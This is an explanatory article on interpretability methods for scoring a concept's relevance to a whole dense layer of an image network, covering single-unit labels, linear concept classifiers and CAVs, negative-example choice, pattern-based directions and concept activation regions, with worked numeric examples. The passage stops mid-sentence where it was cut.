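# Measuring how relevant a concept is to a whole dense layer rather than to a single neuron

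## What a dense layer's activation space is, and what it means for a concept to be relevant to it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "kitchen", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. Instead of writing the rules for these computations by hand, engineers run the network on many examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings until the outputs mostly match. The trained network may sort photographs very well even though nobody can say what the numbers computed by its middle layers represent. Interpretability research tries to find out. One of its standing questions is whether the numbers in a given layer reflect a property that people recognise in the input, such as a crosswalk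 in a street scene, and if so, where in the layer.

A network can distribute its representation of a concept over several neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this idea back to a 1986 discussion by Hinton and co-workers. When deep networks became practical in the 2010s, researchers still began mostly by inspecting individual neurons by hand. Between 2016 and 2019, many turned to training small classifiers, called probes, on the activity of a whole layer. Both methods are still used, and they can give quite different answers about the same layer.

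### The layer and its space

In a dense layer, every neuron receives every output of the layer before it. The whole computation fits in one formula:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, W is a table of weights with one row per neuron, b is a list with one bias per neuron, and h is the layer's list of outputs. Each neuron, or unit, multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight in its row, adds up the products and adds its bias. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that input. For example, a unit might have weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 1, the total and the activation are both 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If they are 1 and 2, the total is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the activation is 0.

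An input's activation vector is the list of all the layer's activations for that input. The layer's activation space is the space of all possible activation vectors, with one axis for each unit. If a layer has two units, each input's activations can be plotted as a point on graph paper. A layer with 64 units has a space with 64 axes, which nobody can picture, but distances, directions and dividing lines work there as they do on paper. Looking at a single unit means keeping one coordinate of every point and ignoring the other 63.

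Dense layers with 64 units recur in the literature on this subject. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) studies one near the end of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. Running a set of photographs through the network and saving the layer's activations gives a table with one row per photograph and 64 columns. Each column contains one unit's activations for all the photographs, and each row gives one photograph's position in activation space. Single-unit methods analyze the table column by column, while a whole-layer measurement uses complete rows.

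No part of such a table is labelled "crosswalk". The researcher has to supply the concept, meaning a property that people can name and recognise, through positive examples that show the property and negative examples that do not. The method treats whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples as the concept "crosswalk".

### Naming units one at a time

The older and simpler way to connect concepts with a layer is single-unit labelling. The researcher collects the inputs that activate a unit strongly, finds what they share and what the weakly activating inputs lack, and names the unit after it. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) did this for one of their 64 units in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. The unit's highest activation over all photographs was 10.90, so they took photographs that reached at least 80% of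 this value (8.72) as positive examples and those at or below 20% (2.18) as negative ones. A logical search through about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia then returned "cross walk" as the description that best fitted the positive examples and not the negative ones. This name is only a hypothesis until it is tested on new pictures.

A name of this kind is sometimes good. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Bau and co-workers, who found units with recognisable meanings and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them. But the method fails in two typical ways.

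A label can fail because its unit also fires for other things. The crosswalk unit activated for 89% of new crosswalk pictures, but also for 29% of pictures retrieved under other labels. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem using two terms from search engines, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the concept's pictures that activate the unit, and precision is the share of the activating pictures that show the concept. A label can have high recall but poor precision. Most pictures contain no crosswalk, so even a modest rate of stray activations can mean that the unit usually fires for something else.

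Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found the same thing in AlexNet, an early deep image network. They studied convolutional layers, where the counterpart of a unit is a filter that scans the whole image. One late filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best single match for at least 20 different concepts. Some of that sharing was unavoidable, because they tested an average of 10.7 concepts per filter. But we should expect sharing in general, since a network that processes complicated scenes probably needs more concepts than a layer has filters, and so has to represent at least some of them as combinations of filters. An extreme form of this is called superposition.

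The other failure occurs when no single unit tracks the concept. Fong and Vedaldi trained one classifier per concept on all the filters of a layer and compared it with the best single filter. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 88% of the concepts, and most of the exceptions had very few training examples. That percentage alone is less impressive than it looks, because a combination can match any single filter by giving all the others a weight of zero, so with enough examples it should never do worse. The size of the gain is stronger evidence. For colours, which are among the simplest concepts, it reached a factor of four when the task was to mark or detect the concept in the image. In many images that contained the concept, the best single filter marked no part of it. Galleries of a filter's strongest activations never include such images, so they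 tend to make single units seem to represent concepts better than they do.

Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read out the details of a task from the whole population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for those details. They advise treating the claim that a single unit represents a concept as a hypothesis and checking it against the population, which may support or contradict it. They recommend treating population-level findings with the same suspicion.

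### Two units that fail alone and succeed together

Suppose a layer has two units, and six inputs give the following activations.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | present |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | present |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | present |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 | absent |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 | absent |
| F | 1 | 1 | 2 | absent |

Suppose we use unit 1 alone and count the concept as present when the unit's activation is above 1.5. This rule is right for A, B, E and F. It is wrong for D, where the unit fires strongly without the concept, and for C, where the concept is present but the unit barely responds. No other threshold on unit 1 gets more than 4 of 6 right, and always answering "absent" would get 3. The best threshold on unit 2 also gets 4 of 6. A researcher who examined this layer one unit at a time would find two mediocre detectors and might well conclude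 that the layer has little to do with the concept.

Now add the two activations and answer "present" if the sum is above 3.5. All six answers are right.

On graph paper the reason is plain. A threshold on one unit is a line at right angles to that unit's axis, and no such line separates the two groups of points. The line on which the activations add up to 3.5 runs diagonally, and it does separate them. The direction at right angles to this line, pointing towards the positive examples, is (1, 1): one step along each axis. Researchers call a direction found in this way a concept activation vector, or CAV. A linear concept classifier does the same job in 64 dimensions, giving each unit a weight and setting a threshold on the weighted sum. Its accuracy on examples that it did not meet in training is the whole-layer score. (The 6 of 6 above is not yet such a score, because the same six points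 served to draw the line and to check it.)

### What "relevant" can mean

A concept's relevance to a layer can refer to three separate questions: whether someone can read the concept from the layer's activations, how many units carry it and in what proportions, and whether the network uses it to produce its output. A concept classifier's accuracy addresses only the first.

A concept can be readable from a layer in a weak sense or a strong one. In the weakest sense of "representation" that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, whether or not anyone can use that information. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, call this encoding. They distinguish it from decodability, which requires that some readout from a specified family recover the concept with less than a specified error. In their example, a quantity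 M follows a bell curve centered on zero, and the layer holds only the square of M. The layer carries information about M, because the square fixes how large M is, but it has lost the sign. No readout can therefore get a smaller average squared error than guessing zero every time. Decodability depends on the layer, the family of readouts and the tolerated error. A curved boundary may succeed where a straight one fails, so a poor linear score does not show that the concept is missing.

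The score doesn't show how the units share the concept. If unit 1 instead had activation 4 for A, B and C and at most 3 for the rest, with unit 2 unchanged, unit 1 alone would be enough to separate the two groups. A classifier using both units would still get 6 of 6. A concept can therefore get a perfect score whether it is in one unit or spread evenly over two or even sixty.

Whether the network uses a concept depends on what happens after the layer. Two different networks could share the original six points. In one, the next layer adds the two activations, so moving an input along the concept direction, by raising both activations equally, changes that layer's output. In the other, the next layer computes unit 1 minus unit 2, so raising both equally has no effect on its output. The classifier's score is identical in both networks because its calculation uses only the activations and the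 researcher's labels, not the weights that come after the layer.

Su and Zhang prove that a layer can hold information the network doesn't use. In their example, a layer holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and the network's answer depends only on whether Z is positive. M can be read exactly from the layer, yet changing it never changes the answer. They therefore define a network as using M if setting M to different values changes the distribution of its outputs. Philosophers have proposed much the same requirement. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding proposed in 2023 that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it and the system uses that information to perform its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases the test for use as removing the information and seeing whether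 performance drops.

The gap between what a probe can read from a layer and what the network uses also appears in networks that nobody designed to demonstrate it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs that never contained the outline of a microscope lens. They then pasted the outline into test pictures, gradually increasing its correlation with melanoma. The network could not have learned to rely on the outline, yet the importance that a linear probe assigned to it rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total across all the concepts and diagnoses they examined. Rane and colleagues are arguing for a rival method of their own, but the result is hard to dismiss because they controlled the training data. The outline was visible in the test pictures, so it affected the activations, and the probe detected that effect.

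Dalal and colleagues (2024) examine a 64-unit dense layer in two ways. For each unit, they ask which concepts activate it most. For each concept, they measure relevance to the whole layer as the test accuracy of a classifier trained on all 64 activations. They call concepts with an accuracy of 90% or more "high relevance", and in the 2026 version they describe the same accuracy as the concept's "global footprint" in the layer. This accuracy measures how well a classifier can read the concept from the layer. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that more units are involved, as "footprint" suggests, or that the network depends on the concept, as "relevance" suggests.

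## Choosing the concepts, the examples and the layer

A whole-layer score depends on the network, the examples used to represent the concept, and the layer that supplies the activations. The researcher chooses the examples and the layer before training any classifier. Bad choices can produce a score of 95% that has little to do with the concept, or a low score for a concept that the network represents well in another layer.

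### Where the concepts come from

The simplest source of concepts is the researcher's own list. This works well when the researcher already has a specific question, such as whether a skin-lesion network registers a particular warning sign. It works less well for finding out what a layer contains. Dalal and colleagues object that hand-picking invites confirmation bias, and that a network may not divide up images the way people expect. The scores can't show whether a list is complete, because all ten concepts on it could score highly even if it left out others that matter to the layer.

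A longer list of concepts helps. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses the 20,000 most common English words as candidate labels for single units. It uses CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, to rate how well each word fits each image in a collection, so nobody has to annotate the images. It then labels each unit with the word whose ratings best match the unit's activations across those images.

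The choice of list still matters. Oikarinen and Weng tested their method on the output units of an image classifier, where the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. The average similarity in meaning between label and class name, where 1 means identical, was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words, and 0.97 when the list was the class names themselves. The method returns the best match available, so a strange label can mean that the right word is missing from the list. For the 64-unit scene network, it returned "mississauga", "dallas" and "valencia".

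Dalal and colleagues also tried GPT-4. For each unit, they gave it the object tags of strongly and weakly activating images and asked what the first group had that the second lacked. Many of the answers were whole scenes, with "Kitchen", "Kitchen Scene" and "Kitchen Scenario" given for different units. Such near-duplicates inflate the number of concepts. Scene concepts also make a weak test, because the network was trained to recognise kitchens and nine other scenes, so finding "kitchen" near its output is expected.

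Their preferred source is concept induction, the logical search that named the crosswalk unit. Its three inputs are the unit's strongly activating images (the positive set P), its weakly activating ones (the negative set N) and a knowledge base K, here the hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia classes. Images enter the hierarchy through their object tags, so an image tagged "door" gets a link to the class "door", provided the spelling matches exactly. The procedure then looks for a class description E that, according to K, fits every image in P and no image in N. If no description separates the two sets perfectly, the program returns approximations and scores them by their coverage:

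coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

Z₁ is the set of positive examples that fit E, Z₂ is the set of negative examples that do not fit it, and vertical bars give the number of members in a set. Coverage is therefore the share of all examples that E classifies correctly.

The tutorial *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues) illustrates the idea with a unit that responds to motor vehicles. Suppose the three positive images show a car, a truck and a motorcycle, and the five negative images show a bicycle, a pedestrian, a tree, a bench and a sofa.

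| Description E | Positives that fit | Negatives that do not fit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| vehicle | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| motor vehicle | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 8/8 = 1 |

None of the images is tagged "motor vehicle", so the procedure can find this description only because the hierarchy places cars, trucks and motorcycles under it.

Coverage is misleading when negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With 97 negatives instead of five, none of them a car, "car" would have a coverage of (1 + 97)/100 = 0.98 while missing two of the three positives. In the 64-unit study, the negative sets were larger than the positive sets, and every label had a coverage of at least 0.96. The label "paper towels, jar" reached 0.999, yet none of the 87 new pictures retrieved for it activated its unit. It is safer to look at both the coverage and the share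 of positives that fit the label.

A label that fails for its unit can still be a good concept to test on the whole layer. In this study, CLIP-Dissect, GPT-4 and concept induction all started from the behaviour of single units, so they might miss a concept that the layer encodes only in a combination of units. Such an omission is harder to notice than a failed label. Adding some hand-picked concepts that appear in no unit's label helps guard against it and takes little effort.

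Some concepts are hard to learn from the available images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for common concepts on the features of a general-purpose image network and found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the scenes they were meant to explain. For example, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to learn than "bathroom". A low whole-layer score for such a concept may reflect the images more than the layer. Running the same examples through a second, stronger network helps to distinguish these two causes. The number of concepts also matters to readers, since most of the 125 people in the paper's user study wanted explanations with no more than 32.

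### What the negative examples decide

Because the examples define the concept, changing the negatives changes what the score measures. If the positives are pictures of crosswalks and the negatives are pictures of kitchens, asphalt, sky and parked cars separate them just as well as white stripes on the road. The classifier could score 98% on a layer with no trace of crosswalks, as long as the layer distinguishes streets from kitchens, which a scene network learns to do. If the negatives are streets without crosswalks, asphalt and sky appear in both sets and no longer separate them. A researcher could report either result as the score for "crosswalk", although the first only tests for street scenes. Dalal and colleagues define the negatives for their classifiers as images without the concept, and both the kitchens and the streets meet that definition.

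In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurately a classifier can detect a concept when its training images contain no examples of it. They used 148 kinds of object and an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For "horse", they trained an ordinary linear classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing horses, and trained a second classifier to tell these false positives from ordinary negatives. Classifiers trained in this second way detected the real concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing.

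The directions of the two classifiers were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

These numbers don't prove that the ordinary classifiers relied on background. A classifier trained on false alarms that included cows could do well on horses simply because the two animals look rather alike. In a more direct test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and the average accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 0.83 to 0.55. That probably overstates the problem, because cut-and-pasted images are odd in themselves. Even classifiers trained with the outlines of the objects got no more than 0.61 on them. But it is hard to explain the whole drop by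 the oddness of the images, and reliance on background is the obvious candidate for much of the rest.

The remedy is to choose negatives that share the concept's usual surroundings. A first classifier's false alarms are a good source. The researcher can run it on new images, check by eye which of the flagged images lack the concept, and add those to the negatives. If the score for "crosswalk" drops sharply when streets without crosswalks replace kitchens as the negatives, most of the original score came from the street.

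### Which pictures, and how many

Web searches quickly supply pictures of almost any concept, and Dalal and colleagues aimed to collect up to 200 per label from Google Images. But these pictures can differ from the photographs used to train the network. Most of the crosswalk pictures they show failing to activate the crosswalk unit are computer-generated, and one is mostly sky, with only a sign to suggest a crosswalk. If many examples are like this, a low score may only mean that the layer responds poorly to computer graphics. Their network had at least been trained on a wider range of pictures than its ten scenes, since they started from a version already trained on ImageNet.

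The positive and negative examples should come from the same source. If the positives come from a web search and the negatives from the network's own data set, the classifier can succeed by recognising web pictures, perhaps from their plain backgrounds or watermarks, and nearly every concept will get a high score.

Even two carefully annotated collections can give different directions for the same concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues found directions for 32 concepts in the same network twice, once with images from ADE20K, the collection behind the 64-unit study, and once with images from Pascal. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative. The average scores were good, at 92% for ADE20K and 88% for Pascal, yet the two directions for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08.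 The researchers suspect this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. They advise using images similar to the network's training data. A researcher who wants to apply a direction more widely should also test the classifier on a second collection, where a poor choice of images will lower the score.

Accuracy is easiest to interpret when there are as many positives as negatives. If only 5% of the images show a crosswalk, a classifier that always answers "absent" is right 95% of the time; with equal numbers it would be right 50% of the time. When positives are scarce, the researcher can weight errors on them more heavily during training, but that classifier will still score 95% on a test set with 5% positives. High accuracy with a low share of positives recognised is a warning sign, so it is worth reporting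 both.

A classifier trained on too few examples scores perfectly in training and much lower in testing. In the main experiments of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, each image gave far more activations than there were training images, and all 148 concepts could be separated perfectly in training. When they varied the number of positive and negative examples from 10 to 250 each, the ordinary classifiers kept improving on new images. A simpler method did well with few examples but gained little from more. It takes the difference between the average positive and average negative activation vectors as the concept's direction. A layer with 64 units needs fewer examples than a layer with thousands. The tutorial by Dalal and colleagues suggests 100 to 200 images per concept for checking unit labels, which is also a reasonable starting point for a whole-layer classifier.

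### Which layer

In image networks, early layers respond mostly to lines, colours and textures, and later layers to things like faces, boxes and roads. Dalal and colleagues chose a dense layer near the output because most classes in their hierarchy resemble the latter. The same layer would be a poor choice for measuring "striped" or "red". In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) note that higher layers lack information about low-level features, and therefore combine activations from all levels of the network to predict concepts. A low score for "striped" in a late layer doesn't show that the network never detected stripes.

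A researcher who doesn't know which layer to examine can train a separate classifier on each one. In *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) do this with a toolbox called BAGEL, which trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, for every concept and layer. It then averages the probabilities over all images of a class, such as cats, and shows how the average changes from layer to layer. Colours and textures appeared mainly in earlier layers and object parts in deeper ones. In a network trained to tell cats from dogs, the last layer typically raised the probabilities of concepts relevant to the class and lowered the others.

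These curves depend on accurate concept labels. For data sets without annotations, Chorna and colleagues used CLIP to label which images contained which concepts, so its mistakes became errors in the reference labels. Average probability is also different from accuracy. To find where a concept becomes decodable, it is better to compare test accuracy across layers on the same images and look for the first layer where it is clearly above chance.

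The layer with the highest accuracy is not necessarily the best choice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers where moving the activations along the "dog" direction did not favour the network's dog-breed outputs over the others. They suspect the classifiers in these layers were detecting something other than dogs, but say the link between layer and concept needs more study.

Convolutional layers need average pooling before the classifier is trained. Each filter in these layers produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. Without pooling, a crosswalk on the left and a crosswalk on the right activate different entries, and the classifier has to learn both cases separately. Pooling replaces each grid with its mean, so a 2 × 2 grid containing 0, 0, 0 and 8 becomes 2 wherever the 8 is. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues pooled the grids, the accuracy of ordinary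 classifiers rose from 0.83 to 0.85, and the classifiers responded more consistently to mirrored images. A score that changes when the test images are mirrored therefore suggests that the activations were not pooled.

Mean pooling discards location and dilutes small objects. A single 8 in a 7 × 7 grid of zeros gives a mean of 0.16. Taking the maximum instead would keep the 8, but one stray activation could then determine the value for the whole image.

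Text networks often produce one activation vector per token (a word or part of a word). Since texts differ in length, the researcher has to average these vectors or choose one, such as the last. Some networks do this internally. For example, the news classifier in the tutorial by Dalal and colleagues reads a text word by word and passes its final state, a summary of the whole text, to a dense layer of 64 units. Such a layer produces one number per unit, whatever the length of the text, so its activations can go straight into a concept classifier.

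## Training a concept classifier on all units at once

Once the examples are collected and the layer is chosen, the measurement takes five steps. Dalal and colleagues carried them out on their 64-unit layer for every candidate label. For example, a researcher might start with 200 street scenes with crosswalks and 200 without.

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights stay exactly as its own training left them. Run each picture through it and save the layer's 64 activations.
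2. Stack the activation vectors into a table with 400 rows and 64 columns. Label each row 1 if the picture shows a crosswalk and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Split the rows at random into a training set with 80% of them (320) and a test set with the other 20% (80), keeping the labels balanced in both.
4. Train a classifier to predict the labels of the training rows. Its only inputs are the 64 activations.
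5. Use the classifier to predict the labels of the test rows. The share it gets right is the whole-layer score.

The researcher must use the test rows only for the final evaluation. Two photographs of the same crosswalk should both go in the training set or both in the test set, because otherwise the classifier can get the test photograph right merely because it was trained on the other one. If the classifier has settings to choose, the researcher should compare them on rows held back from the training set.

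Step 4 does not specify the kind of boundary the classifier draws between the two groups of points. Dalal and colleagues tried both a straight boundary and a curved one.

### A straight boundary

A linear concept classifier answers "present" when

w·h + b > 0

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list with one weight per unit, and b is a single number, the bias. To compute w·h, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. For a 64-unit layer, training finds 65 numbers, which are the 64 weights and the bias. The concept activation vector is w, usually rescaled to a length of 1. In the earlier example with two units and six inputs, w was (1, 1) and b was −3.5.

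Other lines would also have separated those six points, for instance a slightly tilted one. The training method determines which line comes out.

A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest empty strip around it. Each training example has a label t, which is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. Training finds the shortest w for which t(w·h + b) is at least 1 for every example. The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the shortest w gives the widest strip. For the six inputs, the result is w = (2, 2) and b = −7. Inputs A, B and C then score +1, D and E score −1, and F scores −3. The boundary is the same line as before, because doubling both w and b does not move it. Input F lies well away from the strip, so removing it would not change the result.

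Real examples rarely separate so neatly, so the usual version of the method allows violations but penalises them. The penalty for each example is max(0, 1 − t(w·h + b)), which is zero for examples on the correct side and outside the strip. Training minimises the average penalty plus λ‖w‖, where the researcher sets λ. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller and allows more errors on the training set.

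Logistic regression turns the same weighted sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and chooses the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. With the weights just given, it would assign the concept a probability of 73% for input A, 27% for D and 5% for F. If a line separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up all the weights always improves the fit, so logistic regression needs a penalty on large weights.

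The choice between logistic regression and an SVM matters little for the score. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, trained both on eight image networks and found average accuracies within five percentage points of each other. Logistic regression was more accurate on six networks and the SVM on two.

### Large weights on unrelated units

The weights in w don't reliably show which units respond to the concept or which of them are most important. Suppose two units both respond to the brightness of a picture, and a crosswalk adds 1 to the activation of unit 1 only.

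| Brightness | Crosswalk | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | present | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | present | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | absent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | absent | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | absent | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Unit 2 has the activations 1, 2 and 3 whether or not there is a crosswalk, so it carries no information about crosswalks by itself. Unit 1 carries some, but it also varies with brightness, and no threshold on it classifies more than 4 of the 6 examples correctly. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 removes the effect of brightness and allows all six to be classified correctly. Training an SVM on this table gives w = (2, −2) and b = −1. The two weights are equally large, although only unit 1 responds to crosswalks and unit 2 helps only by measuring the noise in unit 1.

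Brain researchers faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. The table adapts an example from *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, where one brain connection equals the target minus noise and another equals the noise alone, so the best prediction adds the two with equal weights. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* warns that decoders of magnetic brain recordings often give weight to sources with no relevant signal, because doing so cancels noise those sources share with others.

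The effect is stronger when the units share more of their noise. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) works this out for a concept that raises unit 1 and leaves unit 2 alone. If shared noise with variance s moves both units equally, and each unit also has independent noise with variance v, the least noisy combination gives unit 2 a weight of −s/(s + v) when unit 1 has a weight of 1. With no independent noise, unit 2's weight is −1, as in the table. With equal amounts of both, it is −0.5, and it approaches zero as independent noise grows relative to shared noise. Units in a trained layer usually share much of their variation because they all receive the same inputs, so weights of this kind should be common.

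A unit's scale also distorts its weight. Pahde and colleagues show that if one unit's activations are multiplied by some factor, logistic regression without a penalty divides that unit's weight by the same factor. A unit whose activations never exceed 0.1 may have a weight a hundred times larger than that of a unit that reaches 10, yet contribute no more to the classifier's output. Rescaling every unit to the same spread before training removes this distortion, but not the other one. In the table, rescaling would change the weights from 2 and −2 to about 1.9 and −1.6.

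### Directions from averages

The classifier's score is still correct. The weights combine the units in a way that detects the concept well, and the score measures how well. But a different calculation is needed to find how the layer's activations change when the concept appears. The simplest is to compare the average activations with and without the concept. In the table, the average activation vector is (3, 2) with a crosswalk and (2, 2) without. The difference is (1, 0), which correctly shows no change in unit 2.

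Haufe and co-workers proposed a general way to get from weights to such a "pattern" in 2014, for brain recordings. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* summarises the method in a formula, which for a single concept comes to

a = Σw / var(s)

where s = w·h is the classifier's output before the bias, var(s) is its variance, and Σ is the table of covariances between the units. (A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) In effect, the formula replaces each unit's weight with the covariance between that unit and the output. With w = (1, −1) in the crosswalk table, the output is 1 or 0 and has a variance of 0.25. Its covariance is 0.25 with unit 1 and zero with unit 2. Dividing by 0.25 gives (1, 0) again.

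Pahde and colleagues applied the idea to concept directions. Their pattern-based CAV consists of each unit's covariance with the concept label, divided by the label's variance. They also prove that with two classes it equals the difference between the class averages.

To test which direction was closer to the true one, they built data sets in which they controlled the concept. In one, they added a timestamp to some photographs of melanomas. Because they could produce each photograph with and without the timestamp, they knew how it changed the activations. They compared this true change with both kinds of direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, and repeated the test with brightened X-rays and synthetic birds. The pattern was closer to the true direction in every layer on all three data sets, but the SVM's weights were better at separating pictures with the concept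 from those without.

The difference matters when editing a network. Pahde and colleagues further trained networks that relied on the timestamp, penalizing sensitivity along the estimated direction. Before this correction, VGG16 classified 28% of the timestamped pictures correctly. Correcting along the SVM's weights raised this to 36%. Correcting along the pattern raised it to 69%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 82% to 80%. In another network, ResNet-18, correcting along the pattern raised accuracy on timestamped pictures from 54% to 73% but caused a larger drop on clean ones, from 84% to 76%.

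A pattern also removes only noise that is unrelated to the label. If the pictures with crosswalks contain more cars than those without, the difference in averages will include the effect of the cars. The remedy is still to choose better negative examples.

A direction made from averages can serve as a classifier if we put the boundary halfway between the two averages. Schmalwasser and colleagues do this in FastCAV, mainly because it is fast. FastCAV's average accuracy was 89% on ResNet-50, against 87% for the SVM, and 90% on the larger ConvNeXt-XXL, against 93%. Its directions were also much more stable. When the negative examples were redrawn 30 times for each concept, the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions in ResNet-50 was 0.82 for FastCAV and 0.40 for the SVM. Some of that gap comes from randomness in the SVM's own training procedure.

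These results suggest that averages are good enough for scoring as well, but I would not expect this to hold for a 64-unit layer in which the units share a lot of noise. In the crosswalk table, the halfway rule uses unit 1 alone and gets 4 of 6 right, while the SVM gets all 6. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method, corrects for shared noise by multiplying the difference in averages by the inverse of the covariances within each class. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV gives the same direction only if all units vary equally and independently. When these conditions fail, FastCAV can be much less accurate. In one layer of a vision transformer, it reached 55% and the SVM reached 95%. The two methods differed by more than 25 points for only 2.8% of the directions, and FastCAV did better in most of those cases.

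The size of the layers explains much of FastCAV's success. The layers had more than 100,000 activations on average, and each classifier had 120 training images. That is too few images to estimate how the activations vary together, so a method that skips this estimate loses little. With 64 units and 320 training rows, the estimate is feasible, and skipping it could lose more. It makes sense to use trained weights for the whole-layer score and class averages for the direction.

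### Directions from the boundary

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, computes the direction from the examples closest to the other class. The method finds the nearest negative example for each positive one, and the nearest positive for each negative, then keeps the pairs that lie opposite each other across the boundary. It takes the vector from the negative to the positive member of each pair, scales these vectors to the same length, and looks for the single vector with the highest average similarity to them.

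Walker tested this on a 64-unit layer in a network that classifies handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept and one vector for every ordered pair of digits. A small step along a boundary vector, such as the one from 7 to 0, nearly always raised the network's output for the target digit more than a step along the ordinary CAV did. The sum of the vectors from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 should also resemble the vector from 1 to 3, and such sums matched more often with boundary vectors than with ordinary CAVs.

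Digits are an easy case, though, because the network was trained to separate these classes. "Crosswalk" against "no crosswalk" is messier, and a mislabelled picture in the middle of the wrong group would produce several misleading pairs. The search time also grows with the square of the number of examples. Walker worried that a vector based on a few pairs might fit only those pairs, and checked this by pushing examples of 0 towards 2. Examples throughout the group, not only those at its edge, needed smaller pushes along the boundary vector than along the CAV.

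Boundary vectors do not solve the problem of noise-cancelling weights. If we added many more inputs to the crosswalk table, the points would form two parallel lines, and the nearest pairs would lie straight across the gap. The boundary vector would then point along (1, −1), like the SVM's weights.

### Concepts scattered in clusters

Everything so far assumes that a flat boundary can separate the examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no general reason to expect this. Their example is a network that sorts pictures into tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its output layer computes one weighted sum per class from the last hidden layer and picks the largest, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. To classify the pictures correctly, the network has to arrange its activations so that flat boundaries separate the four animals, but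 its training doesn't require a flat boundary between striped animals and plain ones.

Suppose the layer has two units, and its activations are near (1, 1) for tigers, (3, 3) for zebras, (1, 3) for lions and (3, 1) for cows. No line can separate the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones (lions and cows). The point (2, 2) is halfway between tigers and zebras, so it would have to be on the striped side, but it is also halfway between lions and cows, so it would have to be on the plain side too. A linear classifier can get three of the four groups right by cutting off one corner of the square, but it can't get all four. Yet the layer does distinguish striped animals from plain ones, because the nearest neighbours of every striped animal are also striped.

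The square example shows that a linear classifier can miss a concept, but not that this happens often. It depends on having four groups in only two dimensions. In three or more dimensions, four groups can sit at the corners of a pyramid, where a flat boundary can separate any selection of them from the rest. The same is true of ten tight groups in nine or more dimensions, unless they happen to line up in a special way. A 64-unit layer in a ten-class network has more than enough dimensions for this. The argument is most relevant to narrow layers and to concepts whose examples fall into many clusters.

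Crabbé and van der Schaar's solution is to ask which examples lie nearby. They define the concept density at a point h as

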